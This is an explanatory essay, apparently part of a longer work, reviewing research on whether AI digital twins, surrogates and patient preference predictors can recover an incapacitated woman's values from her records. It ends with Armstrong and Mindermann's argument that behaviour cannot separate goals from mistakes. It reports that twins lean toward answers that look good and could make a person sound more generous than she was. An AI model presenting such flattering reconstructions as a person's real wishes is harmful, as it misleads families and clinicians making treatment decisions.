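Dividing the interview twins' raw accuracy (69.4 per cent) by people's own consistency (79.5 per cent) gives a normalised accuracy of about 87 per cent. But always choosing the most common answer gets about 75 per cent on the same measure. It is better to judge the twins by how much they close the gap between that guess and people's own consistency, which is 20 points before normalising. The interview twins closed half of this gap, and twins built from both interview and survey answers closed two thirds.

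The twins relied mostly on facts. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, a model could infer that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed each person's way of talking, accuracy fell only to 68.7 per cent.

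The twins did worse on the money games, in which players decided how much to share or whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins' predictions were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People's later choices differed from their own earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a twin may be a better guide to the values a person says she holds than to those she acts on.

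### Five distortions

A larger set of tests gave less encouraging results. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking and economic preferences. They then gave 1,784 of these people and their twins the same tasks in 19 new studies. They had registered the studies in advance, along with 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

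Accuracy here is based on how far a model's answer was from the person's, as a share of the scale, which is more lenient than counting exact matches. The twins, which are models built from people's records, scored 74.8 per cent. Models given only demographics scored 74.6 per cent, models given nothing about the person 73.4 per cent, and random answers 62.9 per cent. The twins did somewhat better at telling people apart, with an average correlation of .20 between their answers and people's, compared with .15 for models given only demographics.

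Peng and colleagues identified five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Stereotyping: the twins' answers were closer to those of models given only demographics than to those of the people themselves.
- Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
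- Ideological biases: the twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of technology such as hiring algorithms.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins knew more than people did and made fewer of the usual errors of reasoning.

Representation bias would matter to the woman's family if she was very devout, because a twin might then be less accurate for her than for an occasional churchgoer. The twins also predicted people's answers less well on questions where some answers look better than others, and they seemed biased toward the answers that look good. A twin could therefore make her sound more generous than she was.

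Richer records can reduce some of these distortions. In the 2026 revision of the interview study, the answers of twins given both interviews and survey answers matched the person's 73 per cent of the time and those of a model with no personal information 64 per cent of the time. Twins given only demographics matched the person 61 per cent of the time and the uninformed model 75 per cent. The better-informed twins also matched the person slightly more often than they matched the demographic stereotype, but their choices in the money games were still too rational.

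### How to score well by guessing the typical person

Suppose 100 people rate how important caring for those close to them is to them, on a scale from 1 to 6. Twenty answer 4, sixty answer 5 and twenty answer 6. A model with no information about any of them answers 5 every time. It is exactly right for 60 people, and its average error is 0.4 points. On the lenient measure, its accuracy is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 5, or 92 per cent. If people repeat 75 per cent of their own answers when asked again, its normalised accuracy for exact matches is 60 ÷ 75, or 80 per cent. But its answers do not distinguish the people who answered 4 from those who answered 6.

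A second model predicts an answer for each person that is exactly one point too low. None of its predictions are exactly right, and its lenient accuracy is only 80 per cent, but it ranks all 100 people correctly. It would be much more useful for finding out how people differ, and a few real answers would be enough to correct its error.

Using more questions doesn't solve the problem. Most people rank their values similarly, so a model that always gives the average answer to each question will still correlate well with each person's answers across questions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found this pattern in twins built with several newer models. The twins matched the highs and lows in each person's answers fairly well, but on single questions, the correlations between the twins' answers and people's own answers were mostly below .30.

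Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested how much a person's own writing helps a language model answer for them. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a Big Five questionnaire as each person. They also ran the models without any posts. For openness, the average error on a five-point scale was 0.49 points for Gemma and 0.50 for GPT-4 with the posts, but 0.47 for both Gemma and Llama without them. The posts helped with some traits and models, but not consistently, and adding more text did not reliably reduce the error.

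The average also doesn't show how large the errors were for unusual people. GPT-4 was off by about 0.2 points for the quarter of people highest in openness and about 1.1 points for the lowest quarter. It described nearly everyone as fairly open, which was true of most people in the sample.

The models in this study were small or old, and the posts averaged fewer than 900 words per person, far less than ten years of messages. But the study's main baseline was easy to beat. The baseline was a random score drawn from the general population for each person. If scores follow a bell curve, always guessing the population average gives errors about 29 per cent smaller than drawing scores at random.

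In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) used a stronger baseline, the average answer that other people gave to the same question. This baseline beat the language models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The models' predictions explained between 1.8 and 10.8 per cent of the variance in individuals' departures from that average.

Most of the variation the models missed was stable over time. In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61 per cent of the variance in their departures from the average was stable, while the twins explained about 5 per cent. The twins' predictions did reflect some personal information, because when Ahn and colleagues swapped predictions between people in another dataset, the variance explained fell from 4.4 per cent to almost zero.

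No average answer from other people exists for a decision that only this family faces, so a twin's general knowledge of what people tend to want could still be useful. But the family should know that the twin is giving them general knowledge. They could ask the AI the same question twice, once with the woman's records and once with only her age and sex. If the answer stays the same, her records probably contributed little to it. The same check is useful for programs that predict what incapacitated patients would choose.

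### Records help most when they cover the question

Twins do much better in some studies than in others. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. The best correlation across people was .59, about three times the figure from the 19 studies.

The most likely explanation is how closely the records relate to the questions. The German twins answered questions from the same survey that supplied their data, while the twins in the 19 studies were given new tasks that often had little to do with their records. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single dataset. On ten questions about support for policies, the individual views that the twins captured accounted for 13.4 per cent of the variance in how people's answers departed from the average.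 On 29 other questions, they accounted for only 0.4 per cent, although people's answers to both sets were about equally stable.

More data and newer models do not seem to be enough without this connection. Zhang and Ma found that twins predicted personality almost as well from the most relevant part of a person's record as from all of it. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that twins could reproduce an experiment's average result while providing little information about who differed from it, and that newer models did not reliably change this.

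The woman's long discussions with her husband about moving her mother in could therefore help a twin predict how she would want others to care for her mother. They would help much less in predicting whether she would leave money to a charity she never mentioned, though the twin would answer that question just as fluently.

### Learning a person's moral preferences from twenty choices

A language model may fail to use the right information even when the records contain it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used data from 132 people who each made 40 choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in characteristics such as age and drinking habits. The researchers gave language models 20 of a person's choices as examples and had them predict the other 20.

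Random guessing between two patients is right half the time. The eight language models were right 51 to 64 per cent of the time. This was hardly better than without the examples, which improved four models and made the other four worse. The researchers also trained two simple statistical learners on the same twenty choices. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, was right 77 per cent of the time, and a small neural network 82 per cent.

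Twenty choices were therefore enough to learn a good deal about how a person weighed one patient against another, and more than the language models recovered. Some of what was learned may have been preferences that most people share, such as saving the younger patient. The comparison could not rule this out because it did not include a learner trained on other people's choices.

The test used only models from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newest, gained the most from the examples, rising from 58 to 64 per cent, so current models may do better. They could also avoid the problem by writing a short program that fits a decision tree to the person's choices, instead of predicting directly from the prompt.

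The kidney choices suited simple learners unusually well because they all had the same form and involved the same few characteristics. The woman's messages don't set out her choices in this way. An AI would first have to find comparable decisions in them, such as the times she chose between work and her mother, and record what was at stake in each. Mistakes in this step would carry over into the learner's conclusions.

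### A model of a dead man

All these tests involved people who could still answer questions. Igor Kiriluk, a Russian scientist and transhumanist, died suddenly in September 2022, aged 47. In January 2026, people who had known him began to build a model of him. His mother agreed to the project and contributed memories, recordings and photographs. The developers collected some 4,000 pages in all, including about 2,000 pages of his private communications and 1,300 pages of his scientific publications.

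The model is more elaborate than a typical twin. For each reply, a chain of about 25 steps retrieves relevant records and memories, chooses a mood and adds bodily sensations, some at random. Claude plans the reply, Gemini writes it and Claude edits it. The developers combined the two because Claude alone wrote too neatly to sound like him. The model also has a virtual garden and, at his mother's request, a ginger cat.

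Kiriluk's closest friend said that the model conveyed his style, slang and interests very accurately. A model could get all of these right and still be wrong about which of his values he would have put first when they conflicted. Kiriluk can't fill in a values questionnaire, and the developers haven't reported comparing the model's choices with his own. If his friends found one of its decisions characteristic of him, they would be comparing it with their own picture of him, which may reflect projection and affection, as any other informant's account may.

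The model stores what people tell it and gives more weight to six trusted people. After 22 days, the memory from these conversations was more than 40 per cent as large as the original text file. Corrections from people who knew him may improve the facts, but they also make the model less independent of those people. If its later answers about his values match theirs, that may only be because they told it what to put in its memory.

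The developers could still run a partial test by building a second model only from records up to 2020, without any later conversations, and having it predict decisions that Kiriluk described in 2021 and 2022.

A living person can correct a model of themselves. *Sideloading* (Turchin, 2024) describes how Alexey Turchin built a model of himself from lists of facts, diaries and chat logs, then adjusted it whenever it got something wrong. In one conversation, it produced the false claim that he had been thinking about the risks of AI since the 1990s. Turchin recognised the error, but after his death a reader might have believed it. He estimated that the model was right about 70 per cent of the facts but captured only 20 per cent of his style and personality. These are one man's impressions of his own model, but they suggest that a model can get most of the facts right and still miss much of a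 person's style and personality.

### How much information separates one person from another?

Whether anyone could ever build a good model of a dead person depends partly on how much people differ. In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, the essayist Gwern argues that they differ by surprisingly little information. By one estimate, describing all the connections in a brain would take 8,000 terabytes, far more than anyone could write in a lifetime. But much of the brain does things that everyone's brain does, such as seeing and moving, so a model of a particular person could start from a general human model and add only the differences.

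Gwern gives several reasons to think that the differences are small. A 1986 estimate put everything an adult remembers at about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. People's traits are also correlated, so a few facts about someone help predict many others. Some of what remains unpredictable is random day-to-day variation, which a model wouldn't need to reproduce.

Gwern estimates that intelligence and personality tests provide 1 to 100 bits, an autobiography less than a megabyte, and a lifetime of emails, chats and other writing less than 10 gigabytes when compressed. He considers the test results cheap and useful but far from enough to preserve someone's identity.

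Describing a person's values takes much less information than describing their whole identity. There are 19! ways to rank Schwartz's nineteen values, so a complete ranking takes at most about 57 bits, which would fit in eight characters of ordinary text. The real figure is lower because most people rank their values similarly. The woman's phone holds far more than 57 bits, but most of them may concern dinner plans and train times, and recovering her values depends on whether the phone also holds the few bits that distinguish them.

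*AI Reading Group Thoughts (2/?)*, an account of a discussion about reconstructing people from their records, raises the possibility that important parts of a person leave no trace. Someone may have had private opinions she never found a reason to mention, or told something only to a friend who is now dead too. If people's characteristics vary independently enough, no amount of intelligence could work these out from the rest of what is known about her. But the account also raises the opposite possibility, that human minds can differ in only so many ways. Each piece of information, however noisy, would then rule out a great many people she might have been.

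The twin studies offer a rough test of these two views. Ahn and colleagues trained a statistical model on some participants' records and their answers to the test questions, then used it to predict other participants' answers. Even with several hundred earlier answers per person, the model explained only about a quarter of the stable differences between people. This suggests that people's answers are less closely connected than Gwern's argument requires. But many of the questions came from unusual laboratory tasks, and better methods might find connections that this one missed. Broad values may also be easier to infer, since they are supposed to affect many choices.

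Suppose the woman dreaded having her mother live with her but told nobody. An AI could discover this only if people who feel that way usually message differently, for example in how long they take to answer their mothers. If they don't, her records would look the same as those of a woman who wanted her mother there, and a twin would give the same answer for both.

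## How well do relatives and AI predict what an incapacitated patient would choose?

The woman's family has to decide whether to continue her treatment. If she left no instructions, the decision will probably fall to her husband as her surrogate. In tests, surrogates correctly predict what a patient would want about two times in three. Computer programs can do about as well using little more than data on what people in general want. The programs that scored higher mostly learned from choices patients made in a test, which an unconscious patient can't take.

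### The standard test

Most US states tell surrogates to use substituted judgment, which means making the decision the patient would have made if she were able. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) give the example of dialysis for a comatose patient. The surrogate should work out whether the patient would have agreed to it, even if the surrogate would choose differently.

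Researchers can't ask a comatose patient whether her surrogate got it right, so they present hypothetical cases to people who can still answer. In one case, the patient imagines that a stroke has left her in a coma and on a breathing machine, and that after a few months her doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake up. She says whether she would want doctors to revive her if her heart stopped, and her surrogate separately predicts her answer.

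*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by the same three researchers, pooled 16 studies of this kind, covering 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found a similar median of 71 per cent in studies that included dementia or other cognitive impairment. About half of the results were between 64 and 75 per cent.

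As with digital twins, the surrogates' score of 68 per cent means little until it is compared with a guess based on what most patients would choose. If 70 per cent of patients would refuse a treatment, always predicting refusal would be right 70 per cent of the time, so 68 per cent is weak evidence that surrogates know how a patient differs from other people. Surrogates may also predict less accurately at a real bedside, when they are grieving and short of sleep.

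Some relatives predict more accurately than others. In one study of 249 couples that Clayton and colleagues include, wives were right 74 per cent of the time and husbands 69 per cent. For a scenario about Alzheimer's disease, the figures were 70 and 59 per cent. Another study found that spouses were more accurate than adult children.

### Does talking beforehand help?

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* found that surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient predicted the patient's choices no more accurately than those who had not. It also found that surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin appointed by law.

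Other evidence is mixed. Clayton and colleagues include a study of 300 pairs in which the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient had talked to the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care. If a surrogate would be right 60 per cent of the time without such a talk, those odds would mean being right about 74 per cent of the time with one. But in a study of 2,750 pairs, surrogates were uncertain less often if the patient had discussed the subject with someone, but they were no less often wrong.

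Talking about the end of life does seem to make surrogates more confident. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, studied 153 people in Britain who were in relationships. Those who had discussed the end of life with their partner felt they knew their partner's wishes better, and people who felt this were more confident in their decisions. Yet they were no more likely to decide as they predicted their partner would. The researchers did not question the partners, so the study can't show whose predictions were right. Still, an AI that interviews the woman's husband should not treat his confidence as a sign of accuracy.

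Surrogates may also find it hard to imagine the illness. In an experiment with only 14 pairs, all eight surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with two of the six who only heard a description.

*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues, 2019) tested whether relatives know a patient's broader outlook, even if they misjudge particular treatments. Each of 90 pairs of spouses, siblings, or parents and children ranked 47 statements about the end of life. The relatives' predictions were not good enough here either.

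Relatives of people with dementia also tend to underestimate how much the patient cares about things. In one study of 267 patient-relative pairs, relatives could generally tell which values mattered, but underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24 values. In another, of 228 pairs, they underestimated how much patients wanted to avoid being a burden. This looks like a bias that relatives share, so asking more of them would not remove it. Part of it may be harmless, because if relatives rate everything lower, they could still rank the patient's values correctly.

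### Surrogates' own wishes

When surrogates are wrong, they tend to choose what they would want for themselves. In three studies published between 2001 and 2005, surrogates' own preferences explained more of the variation in their decisions than the patients' preferences did. This projection can look like knowledge of the patient, because a husband who always gives his own answer will still be right whenever he and his wife agree. If 70 per cent of people would refuse a treatment and the couple's wishes are unrelated, he will be right 58 per cent of the time (.7 × .7 + .3 × .3), and more often if they tend to think alike.

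Batteux and colleagues separated what surrogates predict from what they decide. Participants imagined having a life-threatening illness and being offered a burdensome treatment. The treatment would restore their health if it worked, but if it failed, it would leave them bedbound in one scenario and unaware in the other. The researchers lowered the chance of success in steps from 90 to 10 per cent and noted when each person stopped accepting treatment. Everyone answered three times: for themselves, as they thought their partner would, and as the person deciding for their partner.

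On average, participants predicted that their partner would stop accepting treatment at almost the same point as they would. But when they decided for their partner, they accepted treatment at chances about 7 percentage points lower than for themselves, and about 5 points lower than they thought their partner would accept. Participants' wishes for themselves also helped explain these decisions after the researchers controlled for their predictions.

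*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020), a smaller study by the same researchers, suggests why. The researchers gave similar scenarios to 12 couples with an average age of 68 and then interviewed them. The participants overwhelmingly said they meant to follow their partner's wishes, but they again accepted more treatment for their partner than for themselves because they wanted to give the partner a better chance of living. When unsure what their partner wanted, some relied on what they had chosen for themselves.

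The woman's husband could therefore misreport her wishes because he assumes she wants what he wants, or because he cannot bring himself to let her die. An AI could ask him three questions: what he would want in her place, what he thinks she would want, and what he would decide. If his second and third answers differ, the second is better evidence of her wishes. If his first and second answers are the same, the AI should ask what she said or did that makes him think she would want that.

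### Predicting from what most people want

A population-based preference predictor predicts a patient's choice without using a surrogate. It estimates how many people like the patient would want a treatment in her circumstances, and picks the more common answer. A full version would use characteristics such as age, sex and religion.

Shalowitz and colleagues did not have enough data for that, so they tried a single rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and don't want it otherwise. The researchers applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies of surrogates. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and the surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent. Both scores were higher than the surrogates' usual 68 per cent, probably because these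 scenarios were easier.

A rule that used no information about individual patients had predicted their choices as accurately as the people closest to them. But the rule and those people can be wrong about different patients. In one of the surveys, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said that they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that everyone in such a coma would refuse treatment, so it is wrong about every patient who would want to be kept alive. A husband may know that his wife would want this. The woman's family should therefore start from the general pattern and ask what evidence there is that she was an exception.

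More recent predictors use machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One of its three models used only demographic data, another used information a hospital would probably have on record, and the third added richer information about the person's own preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, on people whose answers the model had not seen in training.

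The demographic model also beat the partners, so personal information accounts for only part of the personalised model's lead over them. The personalised model scored 70.6 per cent. If the partners scored the usual 68 per cent, adding personal information improved on the demographic model by less than three points. The personalised model also relied on survey answers, so its result shows little about what an AI could learn from ten years of messages.

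### Predicting from the patient's own choices

A language model can instead learn from a patient's earlier decisions. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose choices they had generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost.

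GPT-4 predicted 20 of a patient's choices with about 70 per cent accuracy when given the patient's other 28 choices as examples. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five examples to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 did better when the two treatments in a choice differed more obviously.

The researchers later described the preferences in this kind of data as homogeneous, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-4 can tell patients apart. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) addressed this with 605 synthetic patients whose preferences differed. Each patient made six choices between kidneys offered for transplant. GPT-4 predicted one of these choices with 75.5 per cent accuracy after seeing one of the patient's other choices, and with 80.0 per cent accuracy after seeing all five.

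Most of that accuracy probably came from general knowledge, such as that patients prefer a kidney that works for longer. One example can't show much about how a patient weighs years of good function against a longer wait, and four more examples added only 4.5 points. Synthetic patients may also be easier to predict than real ones, because a formula produced their choices and real patients get tired or change their minds. But GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones may do better.

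Real patients may also have no settled preference. In the study of who should get a kidney, simple statistical learners did much better than language models. When Dickerson and colleagues ran a version of that study that allowed for indecision, the neural network's accuracy fell from 82 to 76 per cent.

All these programs learned from choices in the same form as the ones they had to predict, not from old messages or medical records. So their scores don't show how well an AI could work out the woman's wishes from her phone.

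### What medical records leave out

A predictor could use the records that hospitals already hold on many patients. But clinicians write these records to manage care, so the treatment they record may not be what the patient wanted. If a note says that a patient declined surgery, she may have been unable to pay for it, distrusted the surgeon, or misunderstood the offer because nobody found an interpreter.

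If such obstacles are more common in one group, a model trained on the records could learn that people in this group want less treatment. It might then predict that a member of the group who wants all available treatment would refuse it. People who seldom see a doctor have little in their records, so the model has to rely on patterns from patients who visit more often and may want different things.

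*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but common worries were that hospitals might use one to deny expensive care and that it might be biased against minority groups. The interviewees also wanted surrogates to decide how to use it.

An overall accuracy figure would not reveal this bias. Suppose a predictor is right 80 per cent of the time for nine tenths of patients and 40 per cent of the time for the remaining tenth. Its overall accuracy of 76 per cent is better than the average surrogate's, but for the smaller group it is less accurate than a coin toss. Developers therefore need to report accuracy separately for each group. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their rule could not account for cultural and religious differences in what people want at the end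 of life.

Correcting surrogates can create the same problem. Clayton and colleagues include a study of 64 pairs in which, among families that had done little planning, Black surrogates tended to err towards too little treatment and White surrogates towards too much. An AI that assumed every relative leans towards treatment would adjust their answers towards less, making some Black surrogates' errors larger. The study is small, but it shows why a correction that works on average may be wrong for an individual patient.

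### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

In 2024, the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. This would be a language model fine-tuned on a patient's own emails, social media posts, health records and similar material to predict which treatment she would choose. They hoped it would be more accurate than a population-based predictor. They also meant it to answer the moral objection that treating a patient according to what similar people want does not respect her as an individual.

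Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 can't do what its designers want. If the patient's records contain evidence of what she would choose, the family would be better off reading that evidence. If they don't, the model has to rely on information about people in general, and its answer is no more personal than a population-based prediction. The answer could still mislead the family because it would sound like her.

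In Marchegiani's example, Alice is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralyzed if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier she told a close friend she could think of nothing worse than such paralysis. The model could reproduce her statement, but the original conversation would also show that she was serious and had thought about it at length.

In a harder version, Alice's messages conflict. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said she agreed. Recently she told a friend she had begun to doubt this, but she still gave her family the old answer because she feared their judgement. A model trained on all her messages would tend to reproduce the view she expressed most often, even if she no longer held it.

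Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool called the Patient Preference Retriever. It would find relevant statements, quote them with their date and source, and sort them into those for and against treatment. The family and doctors would then weigh them. If there were no relevant statements, the results could show that. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since a search for Alice's views on life support might also reveal an affair. An impartial person could review the results first.

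Such a tool would be easier to check, but it would still have to interpret what it found. In Marchegiani's example, the tool lists Alice's organ donor registration as a reason to think she might refuse treatment, and a remark that her faith matters to her as a reason to think she might want it. But many organ donors would want doctors to do everything possible first, and many religious people would refuse a ventilator.

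The evidence on digital twins supports half of the objection. When a person's records have little to do with the question, twins hardly improve on a general guess, yet they answer anyway. The other half, that a predictor is unnecessary when evidence exists, is less convincing because the evidence may be scattered. The woman may never have written about life support, but hundreds of messages might show how she coped with needing help after an operation, or what she thought when a friend refused chemotherapy. No single message would settle the matter, but a model might weigh them together better than an exhausted family could, although nobody has yet shown this with real patients' messages.

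A developer could also combine the two proposals. Marchegiani mainly criticizes fine-tuning, which blends a person's messages into the model so that nobody can trace an answer back to its source. A system can instead search the original messages and cite the ones behind its prediction. The family could then check whether those messages support it.

### What the P4's defenders reply

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answered similar objections a month before Marchegiani's paper appeared. They accept that a model might fall back on common opinions, but regard this as a technical problem that better training could solve. They also describe a P4 that could justify its prediction by pointing to a dated email. In their example, the patient had written to a man whose father could not communicate after a stroke, and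 had said he would never want to be kept alive in that state himself. A P4 that did this would be close to Marchegiani's search tool, as long as the email is real.

Earp and colleagues mainly argue that critics should compare the P4 with the surrogates who decide now. People have urged patients for decades to write advance directives (instructions for their future care), with limited success. Surrogates are often wrong and find the task distressing, and some patients have no surrogate. A P4 that was only as accurate as relatives could still help those patients and relieve some of the burden on families. It would inform the decision without making it. Earp and colleagues also like the suggestion that it could draft an advance directive for a person to correct while she is still well.

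Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They cite digital twins of 1,052 Americans that were about 85 per cent accurate, and argue that similar accuracy in medicine would be much better than that of most surrogates. But the 85 per cent is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again, and the surrogates' 68 per cent has not been adjusted in this way. If patients repeat 85 per cent of their answers, the surrogates' adjusted accuracy is 68 ÷ 85, or 80 per cent, and the twins' advantage shrinks from 17 points to five. Even then, the two figures come from different questions.

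They also describe the Swiss model as an early prototype similar to the P4. Two of its developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier criticised the P4 for failing to respect patients' autonomy. The model shows that a program can do better than partners on one question about resuscitation. But it didn't read anyone's messages, so it doesn't test the part of the proposal that Marchegiani criticises.

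### Checking a prediction against the real patient

Earp and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to prove to everyone's satisfaction that any predictor is right about an incapacitated patient. There may be no record of what she wanted, and if doctors stop treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her later. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she would choose.

The same difficulty applies to surrogates, so Earp and colleagues argue for comparing them with predictors on the same hypothetical scenarios. They also suggest studying people who are close to losing the ability to decide. Researchers could predict these people's choices from older records, ask them what they want while they can still answer, and ask again if they recover. This would test a system for reading the woman's phone better than anything researchers have tried so far, because the system would have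 to work from records made before the illness.

Even if a predictor matched patients' stated choices well, it would be unclear whether it should aim for those choices. Earp and colleagues agree with the philosopher Ben Schwan that it should look for the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would choose differently. In their example, a man refuses intravenous drugs because he is terrified of needles. They would give him the drugs once he was unconscious, if his deeper values favoured treatment. The standard test, which compares predictions with stated choices, would count a prediction in favour of the drugs as an error.

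## Why can behaviour alone not separate values from mistakes?

The man who refuses intravenous drugs may not want the treatment, or his fear of needles may be keeping him from something he does want. He refuses in both cases, so his refusal doesn't show whether he is acting on his values or making a mistake. An AI that had watched everything he ever did would face the same problem, because any behaviour fits many combinations of what a person wants and how well he pursues it. To choose between them, the AI needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from behaviour alone.

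### Working backwards from actions to goals

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in ways that earn a high total score. A rule called the reward function assigns the scores. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with what a person or animal does and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

Suppose a commuter always takes the slower of two routes home, along a river. An algorithm could try different scores for travel time and scenery until the river route has the highest total. It could then use those scores to predict her route in a city she has never visited, which a record of her habits could not do.

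The algorithm also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's actions follow from their goals. The simplest model is that people always choose the best option. A more forgiving one, Boltzmann rationality, is that they choose better options more often but sometimes slip:

probability of an option ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

The number β sets how careful the person is. If one of two options is worth one point more than the other, she picks it 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when β is 3.

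This model treats mistakes as random, but many real mistakes are systematic. If the commuter wrongly believes that the river route is faster, she makes the same mistake every day, and the algorithm assigns a higher and higher probability to her loving the river. A commenter on *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* gives a more extreme example, in which an alien who saw profitable opportunities all around us, and didn't understand human limitations, might conclude that we don't want to be rich. Another commenter suggests pointing out an opportunity and seeing whether the person takes it, but nobody can do that with the woman in the coma.

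### Three absurd readings of a phone call

An AI could try to learn people's goals and their flaws at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it cannot do so from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p. The planner turns goals into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's good sense and all of her biases:

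p(R) = π

The person's policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows all of π, so more observation would not help. Even then, every possible reward function fits her behaviour, because the planner that turns rewards into behaviour could be one that produces π whatever the reward function is.

Three of the combinations are especially simple. The woman phoned her mother every Sunday, and an AI could explain this as follows:

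- She is perfectly rational. Phoning on Sunday scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, so she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. Phoning scores −1 and anything else scores 0, but she always does what she wants least.
- She is indifferent. She has no goals at all, and phones on Sundays the way a clock strikes the hour.

The AI can extend each of the three readings to everything else she ever did, and all three predict the same future behaviour. But what her family should do depends on which reading is right. On the first reading, they should hold the phone to her ear every Sunday. On the second, they should keep it away from her, and on the third, it makes no difference which they do.

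Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI does without further assumptions, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the most it could lose.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

When many explanations fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that preferring the simplest explanation still doesn't separate a person's values from their mistakes.

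Any complete explanation of the woman has to reproduce her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three absurd readings need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest explanations.

A sensible explanation probably needs more. She might have loved her mother, put off difficult conversations and been easily swayed by prices, and the explanation would have to include how strong each of these tendencies was. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of one person's biases would have to include details like this. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake. People disagree about that between and within cultures, and even with their own earlier answers.

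A sensible explanation of the woman's behaviour also has an almost equally simple alternative, in which all her goals are reversed and she pursues the opposite of what she wants. Both explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, so an AI can't use simplicity to determine even whether she wanted her mother to be happy or miserable.

The claims about the absurd readings and the mirror image are mathematical results, although they depend on using a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex. The mirror image is a problem even if that conjecture is false.

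Reading the woman's messages doesn't solve the problem either, because writing is behaviour too. "I love talking to Mum" is evidence of love only if the AI assumes that she usually meant what she wrote. Most people would accept that assumption, but the AI can't get it from the messages themselves.

### Witnesses have the same problem

Behaviour depends on both a person's goals and how they pursue them. Similarly, a witness's account depends on both the person described and how the witness tends to describe people. If a husband says his wife was generous, he may be describing her accurately, or he may be flattering someone who was no more generous than most people.

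Armstrong uses a similar example in *Learning and manipulating learning*. An AI has to find out whether humans prefer cake or death, and it can ask one of two guards, one of whom always lies. If the guard answers "cake", either he is truthful and humans prefer cake, or he is lying and humans prefer death. The answer rules out two of the four combinations of guard and preference, but the AI still can't tell which one humans prefer.

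Like the phone call, the husband's account has absurd readings. He might always tell the truth, always say the opposite, or call his wife generous whatever she was like.

In practice, an AI would assign probabilities to these possibilities. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent chance that the woman was generous. It assumes that accurate husbands tell the truth and flattering husbands always say "generous". After hearing the husband's answer, its estimate depends on how common it believes flatterers are:

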